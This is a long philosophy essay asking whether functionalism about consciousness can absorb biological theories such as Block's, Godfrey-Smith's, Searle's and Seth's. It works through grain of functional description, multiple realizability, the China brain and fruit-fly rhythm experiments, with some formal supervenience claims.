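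Endicott accepts that roles and occupants may repeat at every lower level. He denies only that the repetition explains how any occupant performs its role. A functionalist can therefore still absorb Block's mechanism, whatever it is, by pointing out that it will also occupy a role. But this doesn't explain why the mechanism should make a difference to what anything feels like, which Block doesn't explain either.

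Johnson finds a different fault near the top of Lycan's hierarchy of levels. Atoms, molecules and cells are different things, with molecules made of atoms and cells made of molecules. But a stretch of DNA, a gene and a carrier of hereditary information are one thing under three descriptions, so nobody could take the carrier of information apart and find a gene inside. Johnson thinks psychological capacities are likewise descriptions of what neurons do, and don't occupy a level of nature above them.

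This seems right about the AND gate. The gate is the neuron itself, described without mentioning membranes or voltages, not something made of the neuron. We can therefore add detail to a functional description either by saying more about the same object or by describing its parts. Both make the description finer-grained, and Block's word "subcomputational" applies to either.

The Brains Blog's *Composition, Realization, and Constitutive Explanation* treats a higher-level property as an aspect of the mechanism that realizes it. On this account, a neuron's computational role is one aspect of what the cell does, and its slower chemistry is another. The computational functionalist and the biologist would then disagree about which aspects of the same mechanism consciousness depends on.

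### Where the descent ends

Block anticipated the argument about lower-level roles. According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, he admits that someone could call his subcomputational mechanisms computational too. He replies that anyone who keeps moving to lower levels will eventually reach something that isn't computational, unless physics itself is a kind of computation. The physicist John Wheeler proposed something like this under the slogan "it from bit", meaning that physical things arise from the answers to yes-or-no questions, but few people would want their theory of pain to depend on that idea.

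Whether we reach something non-computational as we move to lower levels depends on what counts as computation. The blog post points out that if the word applies only to what commercial computers do, perhaps nothing in biology qualifies. If any sufficiently selective passing on of effects qualifies, computation is widespread. Carroll asked Block about a still broader use, on which every physical process is a computation, and Block mentioned the sense in which a river computes the rate at which it erodes its banks. If rivers compute, so do sodium ions, and nothing at the lowest level is non-computational. But this wouldn't help show that a computer could be conscious by running the right program, because the computation that matters might be one that only a river, or only a wet membrane, performs.

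So it is fairer to Block to use "computation" in its ordinary sense and agree that an ion passing through a pore isn't computing anything. The AND gate is a computational role, and computation stops somewhere between the gate and the ion. But the ion still has a role, because what it does in the cell is a pattern of causes and effects. That role is physical, like the role of a heart.

Endicott illustrates the difference with water, which expands when it freezes. Water molecules are V-shaped, and when they bond fully to one another in ice, they form a structure with a lot of empty space. In warmer water, heat keeps breaking the bonds, and the structure partly collapses. This explains the expansion by how the parts are arranged and how they act on one another, without supposing that the water computes its volume. Block's reply therefore shows, at most, that a description of the brain will at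 some point include causal organization that isn't computational. A functionalist who never said that all roles were computational can accept this.

Andres Campero and colleagues make the same distinction in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, writing that computational organization "does not encompass all organization". Computational organization is abstract enough for very different materials to share it. Physical systems also have causal and structural properties that don't carry over so easily from one material to another, and some of these may be possible in only one material. A role that only one material can fill is still a role, though critics will say that functionalism is trivial if it allows roles that fine-grained.

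Campero and colleagues classify each challenge to digital consciousness in two ways. They ask what it is about, using three levels that they take from the vision scientist David Marr:

- which outputs a system gives for which inputs
- the procedure by which it gets from one to the other
- the physical structure that carries out the procedure

These levels are three ways of describing one system, whereas Lycan's are levels of size. The paper also grades each challenge by its force. The weakest challenges count only against computational functionalism, others make digital consciousness hard to achieve in practice, and the strongest rule it out.

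Campero and colleagues put most biological views at the level of physical structure. Their heading "biological complexity" includes Seth, who connects consciousness to the way living things regulate their own bodies, and Godfrey-Smith, who points to interactions and waves of activity in the brain that go well beyond the connections between neurons. Both appeal to what parts of an organism do to one another. Campero and colleagues even call Godfrey-Smith's position "fine-grained functionalism".

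The classification also shows that saying there is more to a brain than neurons firing commits someone to little. She might mean that the chemistry matters in its own right, which is a claim about physical structure. But she might mean that the brain's procedure is analogue, or only that it is more complicated than people had assumed. A computational functionalist could accept that last claim without changing her mind about anything important.

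### Natures behind the roles

As far as anyone knows, the levels end at particles such as the electron, which has no parts and so no internal mechanism that could occupy its role. Physicists describe the electron by its mass, charge and spin, and they explain these properties by what they do, such as how charged things attract and repel one another. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physics describes only structure of this kind and leaves open what has that structure.

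Some philosophers think there is nothing to know about an electron beyond its causes and effects. Others think it must also have an intrinsic nature, which is what it is like in itself. No form of functionalism could absorb a view on which consciousness depends on such natures, because two systems could then match in every cause and effect, at every grain, and still differ in what they experience.

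Panpsychists such as Galen Strawson and Philip Goff hold that these natures matter because they are simple forms of experience. Panprotopsychists hold that they aren't experiences but can add up to experience when matter is arranged in the right way. Block belongs to neither group. He told Carroll that panpsychism just replaces one hard problem with another, which is to explain how many slightly conscious things combine into one conscious human being.

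A defender of biology could say something similar about carbon. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel thinks we can't entirely rule out that carbon is the right stuff for consciousness and silicon isn't. But he objects that sophisticated aliens have probably evolved elsewhere in many different materials, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if only our sort were conscious. This objection has some force, although nobody has observed such aliens. It counts equally against anyone who makes consciousness depend on a rare *causal* property.

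Appealing to hidden natures faces a further difficulty if it is meant to favour carbon. A typical carbon atom has six protons, six neutrons and six electrons, and a typical silicon atom has fourteen of each. If intrinsic natures belong to the particles, carbon and silicon have the same ones and differ only in the number and arrangement of particles. Campero and colleagues mention a possible panpsychism on which only things made of carbon have the right intrinsic profile. Its defender would need a reason to believe this, and biology is unlikely to provide one because biologists study what carbon does.

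Most defenders of biology don't appeal to such natures. Seth thinks conscious AI becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing, which would make little sense if consciousness depended on something that similar organization couldn't supply. Godfrey-Smith (2023) says that an artificial system would need different hardware to be as good a candidate for consciousness as a fly, but he doesn't say that it would need to be made of the same material as a fly. Searle said that a machine could think if it had causal powers equal to the brain's, though he is often read as believing that biological material is special in itself.

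Campero and colleagues note that even people who single out carbon are more likely to say that it is simply a better material to build with. Carbon forms stronger bonds than silicon does, and it combines with oxygen to form a gas that animals can breathe out, whereas silicon and oxygen form a solid, the main component of sand.

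## How fine can a functional role get before functionalism loses its content?

Functionalists can describe any mechanism in the brain as filling a role and add that role to their theory. But a theory that can absorb every discovery about the brain may no longer claim much. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block argued that functionalists who include too little detail attribute minds to things that lack them, while including too much leads them to deny minds to things that have them.

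Block made against functionalism the same two complaints that functionalists had made against their rivals. He calls a theory liberal if it attributes mental states to things that have none, and chauvinist if it denies them to things that have them. Functionalists thought behaviourism was liberal, because a machine could behave like a person without the right things going on inside, and they thought the identity theory was chauvinist, because it leaves out creatures without brains.

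### The nation of China

Block imagined an artificial human body that the people of China control by radio. He chose China because it had about a billion people. Each person carries out one entry in a machine table of the kind Putnam described, one that fits you. Satellites display a letter for the system's current state. One citizen's whole job might be to wait until the letter is G and input 17 arrives, then send output 191 and change the letter to M. For an hour, the nation and the body together pass through the same states you would, and they would have matched you for any other inputs too.

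If pain is a state of the table, the nation can be in pain while every citizen is comfortable. Block thought this very doubtful. He rejected the objection that a nation would be too slow to have a mind, because we might meet intelligent beings who seemed almost motionless until we watched them in time-lapse films. A more serious objection, this time to Block's doubt, is that a brain looks no more promising than a nation, and he agreed that "a hunk of quivering gray stuff" is not an obvious place for experience. But we know that brains can produce experience, because we have both, and we know nothing of the kind about nations. This justifies doubt, which is all he claimed, but it doesn't show that the nation feels nothing.

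A functionalist can also exclude the nation by specifying roles in more detail. The nation matches you only at the level of the machine table, and people with radios interact nothing like your neurons do. Psychofunctionalists, who take their roles from scientific psychology, can require a closer match. Block replied by imagining Martians who enjoy our films and get along well with us, but whose inner processing differs from ours in ways that only subtle psychological experiments would reveal. If pain is a role in *human* psychology, these Martians never feel any. Block called this kind of verdict "crude human chauvinism". A role that mentioned neurons would exclude still more creatures.

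Block found the same difficulty in describing inputs and outputs. If outputs have to be movements of arms and legs, the theory denies minds to snakes and to creatures that communicate by magnetic fields. If they can be anything at all, the theory implies that a rich eccentric could give the economy of Bolivia a mind by taking it over and arranging its debits, credits and growth rates to affect one another just as his own mental states do. Block took it as given that the economy would not then have a mind.

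None of this proves that every grain is too coarse or too fine. Block allowed that there might one day be a "universal psychology" covering humans, Martians and anything else with a mind, which he said would solve the problem. But he saw no way of knowing whether there could be one, and he presented his argument as shifting the burden of proof to functionalists. A functionalist who only adds detail in response to each counterexample hasn't met that burden.

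### Why a finer claim is a weaker one

Let F(*g*) be the claim that no two systems alike in organization at grain *g* differ in consciousness. This is a supervenience claim. A supervenes on B, in the sense that matters here, when no two things can differ in A without differing in B. If *x* ~<sub>g</sub> *y* means that *x* and *y* are alike at grain *g*, and C(*x*) is what it is like to be *x* (or nothing, if *x* has no experience), then:

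$$F(g):\quad \forall x\,\forall y\,[\,x \sim_g y \;\rightarrow\; C(x)=C(y)\,]$$

Here *x* and *y* range over every system that the laws of nature allow, including ones that nobody will ever build. The philosopher David Chalmers defends a claim of this form, which he calls the "principle of organizational invariance". *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) explains that the principle concerns what is possible under our laws of nature. It allows that a system organized just like you might feel nothing in a universe with other laws.

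Grain *g*′ is finer than *g* if any two systems alike at *g*′ are also alike at *g*, but not the other way round. F(*g*) then entails F(*g*′). Any two systems alike at *g*′ are also alike at *g*, so by F(*g*) they don't differ in consciousness, as F(*g*′) requires.

The reverse entailment fails. You and the nation of China are alike at the grain of the machine table, but not at the grain of what happens at synapses. If the nation feels nothing, F is false for the table, yet F could still be true for synapses, because the nation and you are no longer a pair to which it applies. Each claim in this series is therefore weaker than the one before it:

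$$F(\text{behaviour}) \Rightarrow F(\text{machine table}) \Rightarrow F(\text{synaptic chemistry}) \Rightarrow F(\text{physical duplication})$$

F(behaviour) is false if Blockhead, a machine that converses by looking up stored answers, has no mind. Block points out in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* that the machine also counts against the view of philosophers such as Donald Davidson, who rejected behaviourism but still thought that there could be no mental difference without a behavioural one. At the other end of the series, F(physical duplication) is the claim that two systems with the same particles in the same arrangement never differ in consciousness. Nearly every physicalist believes this, and a dualist who thinks that laws of nature tie experience to physics can believe it too.

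F(*g*) entails F(*g*′), so F(*g*′) is at least as probable as F(*g*), whatever the evidence. A functionalist who moves along the series therefore never becomes less likely to be right, but she commits herself to less. If a computer differs from a brain at grain *g*, F(*g*) doesn't imply anything about whether the computer is conscious.

Block himself seems to have accepted F(*g*) at one fairly fine grain. Putnam wanted to prevent swarms of bees from counting as single subjects of pain, so he ruled that nothing capable of pain can have parts that are separately capable of it. Against this, Block imagined people smaller than our elementary particles, living in a distant region where matter is infinitely divisible. They build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them to imitate our chemical elements. Human colonists arrive, eat and breathe the imitation elements, and after a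 few years consist mostly of tiny ships with crews. Block thought the colonists would still feel pain, because the electrochemical mechanisms at their synapses would work as before and, as far as anyone knew, changes that left those mechanisms alone didn't affect the mind.

If fine-grained functionalism amounted only to F(*g*) at the grain of synaptic chemistry, Block would have been a fine-grained functionalist since 1978, and absorbing his view would be easy but rather uninteresting.

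### Rival identities

Most functionalists claim more than supervenience. They hold that being conscious *is* having a certain role, which I(*r*) will stand for when the role is *r*. An identity of this kind implies that everything with the role is conscious and that nothing else is:

$$I(r) \;\Rightarrow\; \forall x\,[\,x \text{ is conscious} \iff x \text{ has } r\,]$$

Adding detail to a claim like this, by contrast, replaces it with a rival. Suppose *r*′ is *r* with an extra requirement, and a robot has *r* but not *r*′. I(*r*) implies that the robot is conscious, and I(*r*′) implies that it isn't. The two claims contradict each other, so a functionalist who moves from *r* to *r*′ hasn't made her old theory more cautious.

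A functionalist who says she can accept Block's chemistry could be making a supervenience claim or an identity claim, and the difference matters. The supervenience claim requires her to give up almost nothing, but it leaves open whether machines can be conscious. If she makes the identity claim, she has a substantive theory, though it may imply that Block's Martians never feel anything.

She might reply that being conscious is having the human role, the Martian role or some other role. Block considered a list of this kind for inputs and outputs, and placed it "somewhere in disjunctive heaven". Such a list would include the creatures she wants, but it wouldn't explain what they have in common that makes them all conscious. Functionalists had mocked identity theorists for using the same device. She could also say that the human role is sufficient for consciousness but not necessary, which avoids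 chauvinism because it leaves open whether Martians are conscious.

The charge of chauvinism matters more if there are Martians, in the broad sense of conscious beings physically unlike us. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* argues that some aliens made of other materials are conscious, without requiring any of them to be our functional duplicates. If the argument is right, consciousness can't be identical to a role that only neurons like ours can fill. But the argument doesn't threaten any F(*g*), because a supervenience claim doesn't imply that creatures different from us lack experience.

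### Two circuits

Three imaginary circuits show how the choice of grain affects what a functionalist is committed to. Each receives two inputs and fires only when they arrive together. The first has chemical synapses. The second has electrical synapses and responds sooner, because no transmitter has to cross a gap. The third is also electrical, but an engineer has added a delay of 0.7 milliseconds (ms). The numbers below are invented and give each circuit's response when both inputs arrive at time zero.

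| Comparison | Chemical | Electrical | Electrical with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes in the first 5 ms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Time of the spike, to 0.1 ms | 1.9 ms | 1.2 ms | 1.9 ms |
| Transmitter released? | yes | no | no |

None of the circuits fires if only one input arrives, or if the inputs are 3 ms apart. So if we count spikes in 5 ms bins that start with the first input, all three circuits behave alike. If we record timing to 0.1 ms, the chemical circuit matches only the delayed electrical one. If we also record whether the circuit releases transmitter, the chemical circuit matches neither electrical circuit.

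No one thinks a single circuit is conscious, so imagine three brains, each built throughout from one of these circuits, that match and differ as wholes just as the circuits do. According to F at 5 ms, all three have the same experiences. According to F at 0.1 ms, the chemical brain and the delayed electrical brain have the same experiences, and the faster one may or may not share them. Once the description includes transmitter release, F implies nothing about how the chemical brain's experiences compare with the others'. If the delayed brain turned out to feel nothing while the chemical brain had experiences, both timing claims would be false. The claim that includes transmitter release would not be refuted, because it implies nothing about that pair.

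Functional descriptions can't all be ranked from coarse to fine. A description of a circuit's timing, for example, is neither finer nor coarser than a description of its transmitter release. The chemical and delayed electrical circuits match in timing but not in transmitter release, and two chemical circuits with different delays would match in transmitter release but not in timing. A functionalist who wants a finer description therefore has to say which details she is adding. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which sorts theories of consciousness by the level at which they describe a system, makes the related point that choosing a level doesn't settle how much detail to include there, such as whether a global workspace must have a limited capacity.

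Whether two circuits seem functionally the same can also depend on how long we observe them. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, notes that a purely electrical nervous system might be very fast but could have difficulty rewiring itself through experience. After a thousand pairings of the two inputs, the chemical circuit might come to fire when only one arrives, while the electrical circuits still need both. A count of spikes in 5 ms bins would then tell them apart. The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, suggests defining a unit's function so that changes to its own state count as part of its output, because they alter how it will respond later.

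An engineer could give the electrical circuits some way of learning, just as she gave one of them a delay. Each such addition would make the electrical circuit more like the chemical one. Engineers and biologists would have to work out how far this could go before the electrical circuit had to contain something very like a chemical synapse. Philosophers can't settle that question by saying that roles are multiply realizable.

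### Are there really many realizers?

Functionalists usually take it for granted that different kinds of brain can realize the same mental state. People and octopuses both seem to feel pain, and their brains are very different, so it seems pain must have at least two realizers. Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, objected that this argument relies on a coarse description of minds and a fine description of brains. The word "pain" covers a good deal of variation. If we described brains just as coarsely, human and octopus brains might have as much in common as human and octopus pain. If we described both finely, the pains would differ as well as the brains, so there would no longer be one mental state with two realizers.

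Bechtel and Mundale also appealed to how neuroscientists work. Researchers divide the brain into areas partly by what each area does, and they compare species in the process. This would be a strange method if the same psychological function could occur in any sort of tissue. But Bechtel and Mundale concluded only that multiple realization is unlikely "within organic life forms", so their conclusion doesn't cover robots.

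*Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to their paper, objects that they looked at the wrong animals. Monkeys and humans inherited their similar brain areas from a common ancestor, so the similarity doesn't show whether a different structure could have done the same job. Traits that evolved separately in different lineages would be better evidence. Multiple realization would be supported if different structures had evolved to do the same job, but the evidence would count against it if similar structures had evolved each time.

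The complaint about mismatched grains is a good one, but it doesn't rule out multiple realization. We always describe a realizer in more detail than the role it fills, since otherwise we would just be describing the role again. A spring mousetrap and a glue trap still do the same job. Bechtel and Mundale rule out only the quick inference from "these brains differ" to "the same mental state has different realizers". Someone who wants that conclusion has to show that the mental states are the same at a grain that matters, which nobody can yet do for consciousness in an octopus.

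Cao's more ambitious argument starts from the idea that a function limits what can perform it. The more demanding the function, the fewer things can perform it. Many things could hold down a stack of papers, but very few could do everything a brain does. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that some psychological states have physically different realizers in different creatures. According to Cao, that was much more plausible when people thought of neurons as units that either fire or don't.

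Neurons also communicate by nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through tissue without a synapse and changes how readily other cells fire. Astrocytes, which people long regarded as support cells, influence synapses and help control startle responses in fruit flies. The neuron may not be the basic functional unit either, because a single branch can sometimes release transmitter without involving the rest of the cell.

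Cao particularly emphasises how the brain's metabolism and signalling depend on each other. ATP, for example, supplies cells with energy, but neurons and astrocytes also use it as a signal. A replacement would have to both work as a good fuel and have the right effects on neighbouring cells. If it broke down into different products, those would need to have the right effects too. Artificial systems usually have a power supply that only supplies power, so they avoid this constraint but also lack the functions that go with it.

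Simulating all this in software may not be feasible. Cao points out that simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. A computer that could in principle simulate every protein in a brain might need more time and space than the universe contains.

Cao's argument doesn't conflict with F(*g*). F(*g*) implies that any two systems with the same organization at grain *g* have the same experiences, but not that there are two such systems made of different materials. It could be true even if only brains were organized like a brain at that grain. Cao draws this distinction herself in discussing Chalmers, and says that she is concerned only with whether the brain's organization is multiply realizable. So a functionalist can accept everything Cao says about nitric oxide and ATP, but then loses the hope that functionalism will apply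 to much outside biology.

That loss depends on all these functions being relevant to consciousness, and Cao's argument is open to question on this point. A brain regulates its blood supply, repairs itself and keeps its owner breathing, but a machine might not need to do any of that to have an experience. Cao is agnostic, or even optimistic, about building other realizers for narrow capacities that a system displays under restricted conditions. Her doubts are about realizing all the brain's functions together. If consciousness depends on only a few of them, it could have many more realizers than a whole brain could.

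One reason to expect the relevant functions to be fairly coarse is that molecules in your brain come and go all the time, yet you remain conscious, so your consciousness can't depend on the exact state of each cell. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares the stable patterns in living things to the spiral shape of a tornado, which persists while the air moving through it changes. Chirimuuta still thinks that cells must be alive to do what they do. The comparison supports a grain coarser than single molecules, but not one so coarse that a nation could count as conscious.

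### Degrees of similarity

Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao with persuading him that hardware matters more than philosophers assume, doesn't think it makes sense to speak of a perfect functional duplicate of someone's brain in different hardware, as philosophers often do. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the supposed duplicate, or two processes that run together in the brain are slightly out of step, he thinks the question of whether the duplicate is still perfect is badly posed. The two systems resemble each other functionally to some degree, and there will nearly always be a finer description on which they differ. This matters most for the argument in which chips replace neurons one at a time, because it depends on the chips doing exactly what the neurons did.

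It also matters for F(*g*), since "alike at grain *g*" has to mean something definite. It can't mean alike to within a millisecond, because if *a* and *b* differ by 0.8 ms and *b* and *c* by another 0.8 ms, *a* and *c* may differ by 1.6 ms, which exceeds the limit. If systems within a millisecond of each other never differed in whether they were conscious, a long enough chain of small changes could lead from a working brain to a system so slow or disordered that it plainly wasn't conscious, with no step at which consciousness stopped. Sorting spikes into time bins prevents this, because every spike falls into exactly one bin. But if one bin ends at 5 ms, spikes at 4.9 and 5.1 ms count as different while spikes at 0.1 and 4.9 ms count as the same, and it would be bizarre if experience depended on where the bins were divided.

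A functionalist can avoid both problems by speaking of closeness instead of sameness. Let *d*<sub>g</sub> be the distance between two systems in organization at grain *g*, and *d*<sub>C</sub> the distance between their experiences. For some fixed number *k*, she could claim that:

$$d_C(x,y) \;\le\; k \cdot d_g(x,y)$$

In words, small differences in organization make at most small differences in experience. No one knows how to measure *d*<sub>C</sub>, and the claim is false if consciousness can switch on abruptly. This version also gets weaker with refinement, as F(*g*) did. Two systems differ at least as much under a finer description as under a coarser one, so refinement can increase the right-hand side and allow larger differences in experience.

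Chalmers's reply to Godfrey-Smith also relies on approximation. Neurons are noisy, so the same operation can give slightly different results each time. An artificial substitute therefore only has to give a result within the range the neuron might have produced. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons' own activity also changes them, so the rules they follow keep shifting, and small differences between a neuron and its substitute will accumulate.

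Chalmers's point seems right about a single operation. If a brain can't control a spike to within 0.1 ms, its consciousness is unlikely to depend on that level of precision. But small timing differences can add up over many operations. In a chain of ten chemical circuits, each triggering the next, the last fires after 19 ms. In a chain of ten of the faster electrical circuits, the last fires after 12 ms. The two chains differ in 5 ms bins, even though the single circuits matched. So two brains can differ at a coarse grain even though each part of one matches the corresponding part of the other at that grain.

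If duplicates are only ever approximate, functionalists can't use perfect duplicates to show that hardware is irrelevant. But an approximate duplicate might still be good enough, and Godfrey-Smith doesn't say that a computer could never reproduce everything that matters much.

### What a fine-grained functionalist still claims

The functionalist's best answer to the charge of emptiness is that even on a very fine-grained view, material matters only through its contribution to organization. In Cao's example, a brain's greyish-pink colour isn't one of its functional properties, but probably no set of green materials could do everything the brain's materials do, so no functional duplicate of a brain would be green. This doesn't show that being the right colour helps to make a brain conscious.

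Some philosophers would say that a functionalism with only one sort of realizer isn't functionalism, because it no longer makes psychology independent of biology. Cao, who calls herself a "chauvinistic functionalist", disagrees because she thinks functionalists were never entitled to assume that independence without empirical evidence. A functionalist and an identity theorist might agree about which actual creatures are conscious but disagree about why.

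The difference in reasons shows up in new cases. Suppose chemists found a substance that did everything glutamate does in the brain, including what it does after it breaks down. Someone who included all of glutamate's effects in the functional role would expect a brain that used the new substance to have the same experiences, while someone who thought glutamate itself was essential wouldn't. Block's colonists, who are made of tiny spaceships, are a more extreme case. A fine-grained functionalist has to say that they still feel pain, while someone who thinks experience depends on the inner nature of real carbon could doubt it. F(*g*) at the grain of chemistry is a weak claim, but it isn't the trivial claim that physical duplicates have the same experiences, because the colonists aren't physical duplicates of anyone on Earth.

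*From cacophony to hierarchy* treats a demand for biological material as a restriction on what may realize a functional description, rather than as a further functional description. On this approach, one could leave the role coarse and limit what can fill it. But if the restriction concerns causes and effects, such as how long a signal lingers between cells, a functionalist can make it part of the role.

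A functionalist can absorb a great deal of biology and still disagree with someone who thinks the material itself is what counts. Block doesn't hold that view, though. He wants to know what to conclude about creatures and machines that work differently from us, and this disagreement doesn't help the functionalist answer that. To answer it, she has to identify consciousness with a particular functional role and give a reason for choosing that role's grain.

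## Do biological theories turn into functional ones when they are spelled out?

Other defenders of biological views have been more specific than Block about which features of living things consciousness depends on. Their theories are an obvious place for a functionalist to look for the role she needs, but she can use a theory only if the feature it requires is a functional role.

A biological theory might require a more detailed computation than the usual theories do, a causal organization that isn't a computation, such as the one by which the heart pumps blood, or a certain material, regardless of what that material does. A functionalist who is willing to add detail can accept the first two requirements but not the third.

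One way to tell whether a theorist's requirement is functional is to ask whether they would accept a substitute, like the imaginary one for glutamate. The requirement is functional if they would accept anything with all the same effects, but not if they would still insist on the original.

### Searle's causal powers

Searle argued that running a program can't by itself produce a mind, because a program only specifies how to manipulate symbols. Brains do produce minds, so they must have causal powers that a program alone doesn't supply. In *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984), he concluded that anything else that produced a mind would need powers at least equal to the brain's. He thought this was trivially true, just as a diesel engine that drives a car at the same speed as a petrol engine must have at least as much power.

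The engines burn different fuels but share a power output, which makes Searle's requirement sound functional. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a September 2026 paper with Seth among its fourteen authors, lists Searle under "organismic functionalism", the view that consciousness requires functions typical of organisms, such as maintaining themselves and sensing their own condition. The paper says his biological naturalism "can be taken as a functionalist theory" because a system made of something else might have the same powers.

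That reason isn't quite enough, since wood and glass can both be spherical, but being a sphere isn't a role. Searle's requirement is functional because he stated it in terms of what brains can bring about, but the only effect he specified was consciousness itself. Defining the role as "having whatever power it takes to produce consciousness" is no more useful than explaining how opium works by saying it has "the power to cause sleep." Searle left it to neurobiologists to find out how brains produce consciousness, and until they do, a functionalist can only promise to add the role to her theory later.

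Searle would also have refused to call himself a functionalist. Seth notes that Searle considered conscious states irreducible, although lower-level brain processes give rise to them. Searle could accept F(*g*), the claim that systems alike at grain *g* never differ in consciousness, for a grain that included all the brain's causal powers. But he would reject I(*r*), the claim that being conscious just is having role *r*, for any role. A functionalist can therefore accept Searle's conditions for being conscious without accepting his account of what consciousness is.

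Searle often compared consciousness to digestion, which needs real acids and enzymes. A program that calculates what they would do to a pizza doesn't digest the pizza. Functionalists can agree, because a stomach's role is to break down food, which the program doesn't do. Requiring a process to be present, rather than merely described, means requiring that something actually fill the role.

### Metabolism as a function

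In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), Godfrey-Smith himself says that his view can be expressed as a kind of functionalism on which fine-grained functional properties matter more than people suppose. He rejects the choice philosophers usually offer between two views. On the first, the right organization is enough for a mind. On the second, a mind also needs the right material, but then it is hard to see what the material could add. His own objection to computers is that they don't do the same things as living systems.

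The properties Godfrey-Smith has in mind belong to metabolism, the chemistry by which cells use energy and raw materials to maintain themselves. It takes place in water at a scale of nanometres, where matter behaves in unfamiliar ways. Water molecules hit each larger molecule in a cell trillions of times a second. The cell's working parts are too weak to overcome these collisions, so they bias the random movements to go, on average, in a useful direction. Even the simplest known metabolism involves hundreds of chemicals, most of which have side effects. The biophysicist Peter Hoffmann, whom Godfrey-Smith cites, argues that devices of this kind can run entirely by themselves only at this scale.

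All this makes a cell very different from a laptop, but it doesn't show that the difference matters to a mind. Godfrey-Smith gives plasticity as an example of why it might. A living system's activity changes how it behaves later, whereas engineers design computers so that running a program alters the hardware as little as possible. He also mentions the many small computations inside each cell and how cells control their own boundaries. Unlike Searle, who dismissed what computers do as fake, he thinks a computer can really perceive, learn and remember in the broad senses of those words, though it does so in a different way.

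He also says that the particular chemical elements might be easy to replace in some cases and hard in others, but that an artificial system would have to match a functional profile that "includes living activity". This is a causal requirement, and much of it isn't computational.

Plasticity is a weak reason for requiring metabolism, though. Godfrey-Smith allows that programmers can make a computer change with use, and artificial neural networks do change as they learn. If metabolism matters to the mind because it provides plasticity, a more detailed computation might provide plasticity without metabolism. He would have to argue that the constant, unplanned changes in living tissue do something that programmed changes don't. He concludes only that we have no reason to think ordinary computers could have experiences relevantly like ours, which leaves open whether they could have experiences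 of some other kind.

### Brain rhythms and fruit flies

By 2023, Godfrey-Smith was placing more weight on nervous systems than on life in general, and he allowed that a conscious artificial system "might not have to be alive". He now held that consciousness depends on two kinds of neural activity together. Neurons send signals to particular other neurons across synapses, and they also take part in large-scale electrical patterns, such as the rhythms that scalp electrodes detect. These rhythms come largely from movements of ions that are too weak to make a neuron fire. In people, the rhythms seem to help combine information within a sense such as vision, and they change with attention, sleep and anaesthesia.

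Godfrey-Smith wanted to know whether the same is true of animals far from us, and he relies on two experiments with fruit flies from the laboratory work of Bruno van Swinderen. In 2003, van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved a shape through a fly's visual field while recording from its brain. They found a response at 20–30 cycles per second, known as the beta range, and a slower wave. The two responses behaved differently:

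| | Beta response | Slower wave |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to the object's shape? | yes | no |
| Sensitive to how light or dark object and background were? | no | yes |
| Changed by reward? | yes | no |
| Much weaker in a sleep-like state? | yes | no |

The slower wave looks like a response to light reaching the eye, while the beta response seems more related to which object the fly is attending to.

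In 2020, Martyna Grabowska, van Swinderen and colleagues showed flies objects that flickered at different rates. When a fly attends to an object, the object's flicker rate shows up in the fly's brain activity. Flies usually prefer larger objects, and when they saw a large and a small object together, their brain activity matched the large one's flicker more closely. The researchers then associated the smaller object with reward by using light to switch on a reward circuit in the flies' brains. Afterwards, the flies were more likely to attend to the smaller object. Its flicker also became synchronized with the brain's own beta rhythm, which is faster than the flicker.

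Together, these experiments are good evidence that a fly's brain, with about 200,000 neurons, selects among objects according to their value to the animal, and that a rhythm across much of the brain accompanies this selection. But the researchers changed only the reward and did not manipulate the rhythm, so the rhythm might produce attention, result from it, or accompany it without contributing to it. To find out which, someone would have to disrupt the rhythm while leaving the rest of the fly's brain working normally.

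The experiments also leave open whether the fly experiences anything. Godfrey-Smith's 2016 paper explains why some scientists would doubt that it does. In mammals, one stream of visual processing guides reaching and steering, apparently without producing any visual experience, while another recognizes objects. Experience may have arrived late in evolution, with brains that build a detailed inner model of the world, and flies may select objects without experiencing anything. Godfrey-Smith prefers the view that simple experiences such as pain and thirst came first and that later brains transformed them.

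Godfrey-Smith argues from the structure of experience that the rhythms matter to experience itself. A person's total experience at any moment includes something in the foreground, other things in the background, a sense of the body, and a mood that affects all of it. Large-scale brain activity has a similar character, because each of the senses can disturb the same overall pattern. He thinks this similarity helps to explain experience in a way that Block's appeal to chemical signalling doesn't.

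Block raised a good objection to Godfrey-Smith's view. Electric lights and screens expose our brains to flicker at many frequencies. If brain rhythms matter so much to consciousness, why doesn't this flicker have obvious effects on it? Godfrey-Smith reports the objection but offers no answer beyond calling it a "good question."

Godfrey-Smith describes a similarity between experience and a single state that many influences can alter at once. A computer program could have a state like this, for example a large set of numbers that every sensor updates. If this similarity explains experience, a more detailed computation might be enough, and the ions would be unnecessary. Godfrey-Smith doesn't accept this. He says that an artificial system would need "something physically like" the brain's dynamics, and that it must have these properties and not just model them. This requirement is causal and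 physical, so functionalists can absorb it, but his explanation of experience supports only the more abstract part of it.

### Seth on staying alive

Seth's biological naturalism is the claim that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He starts from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the predictions that turn out wrong. What we consciously perceive is the brain's best guess about what is causing the signals.

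The brain also makes predictions about the inside of the body, mainly to control it. It can treat a predicted blood pressure as a target, for instance, and make the prediction come true by acting on the heart and blood vessels. Seth uses this to explain why emotions differ from visual experiences. In his account, vision presents objects in space because its predictions serve to find out what is there, while emotions feel good or bad because the predictions behind them serve to keep the body alive.

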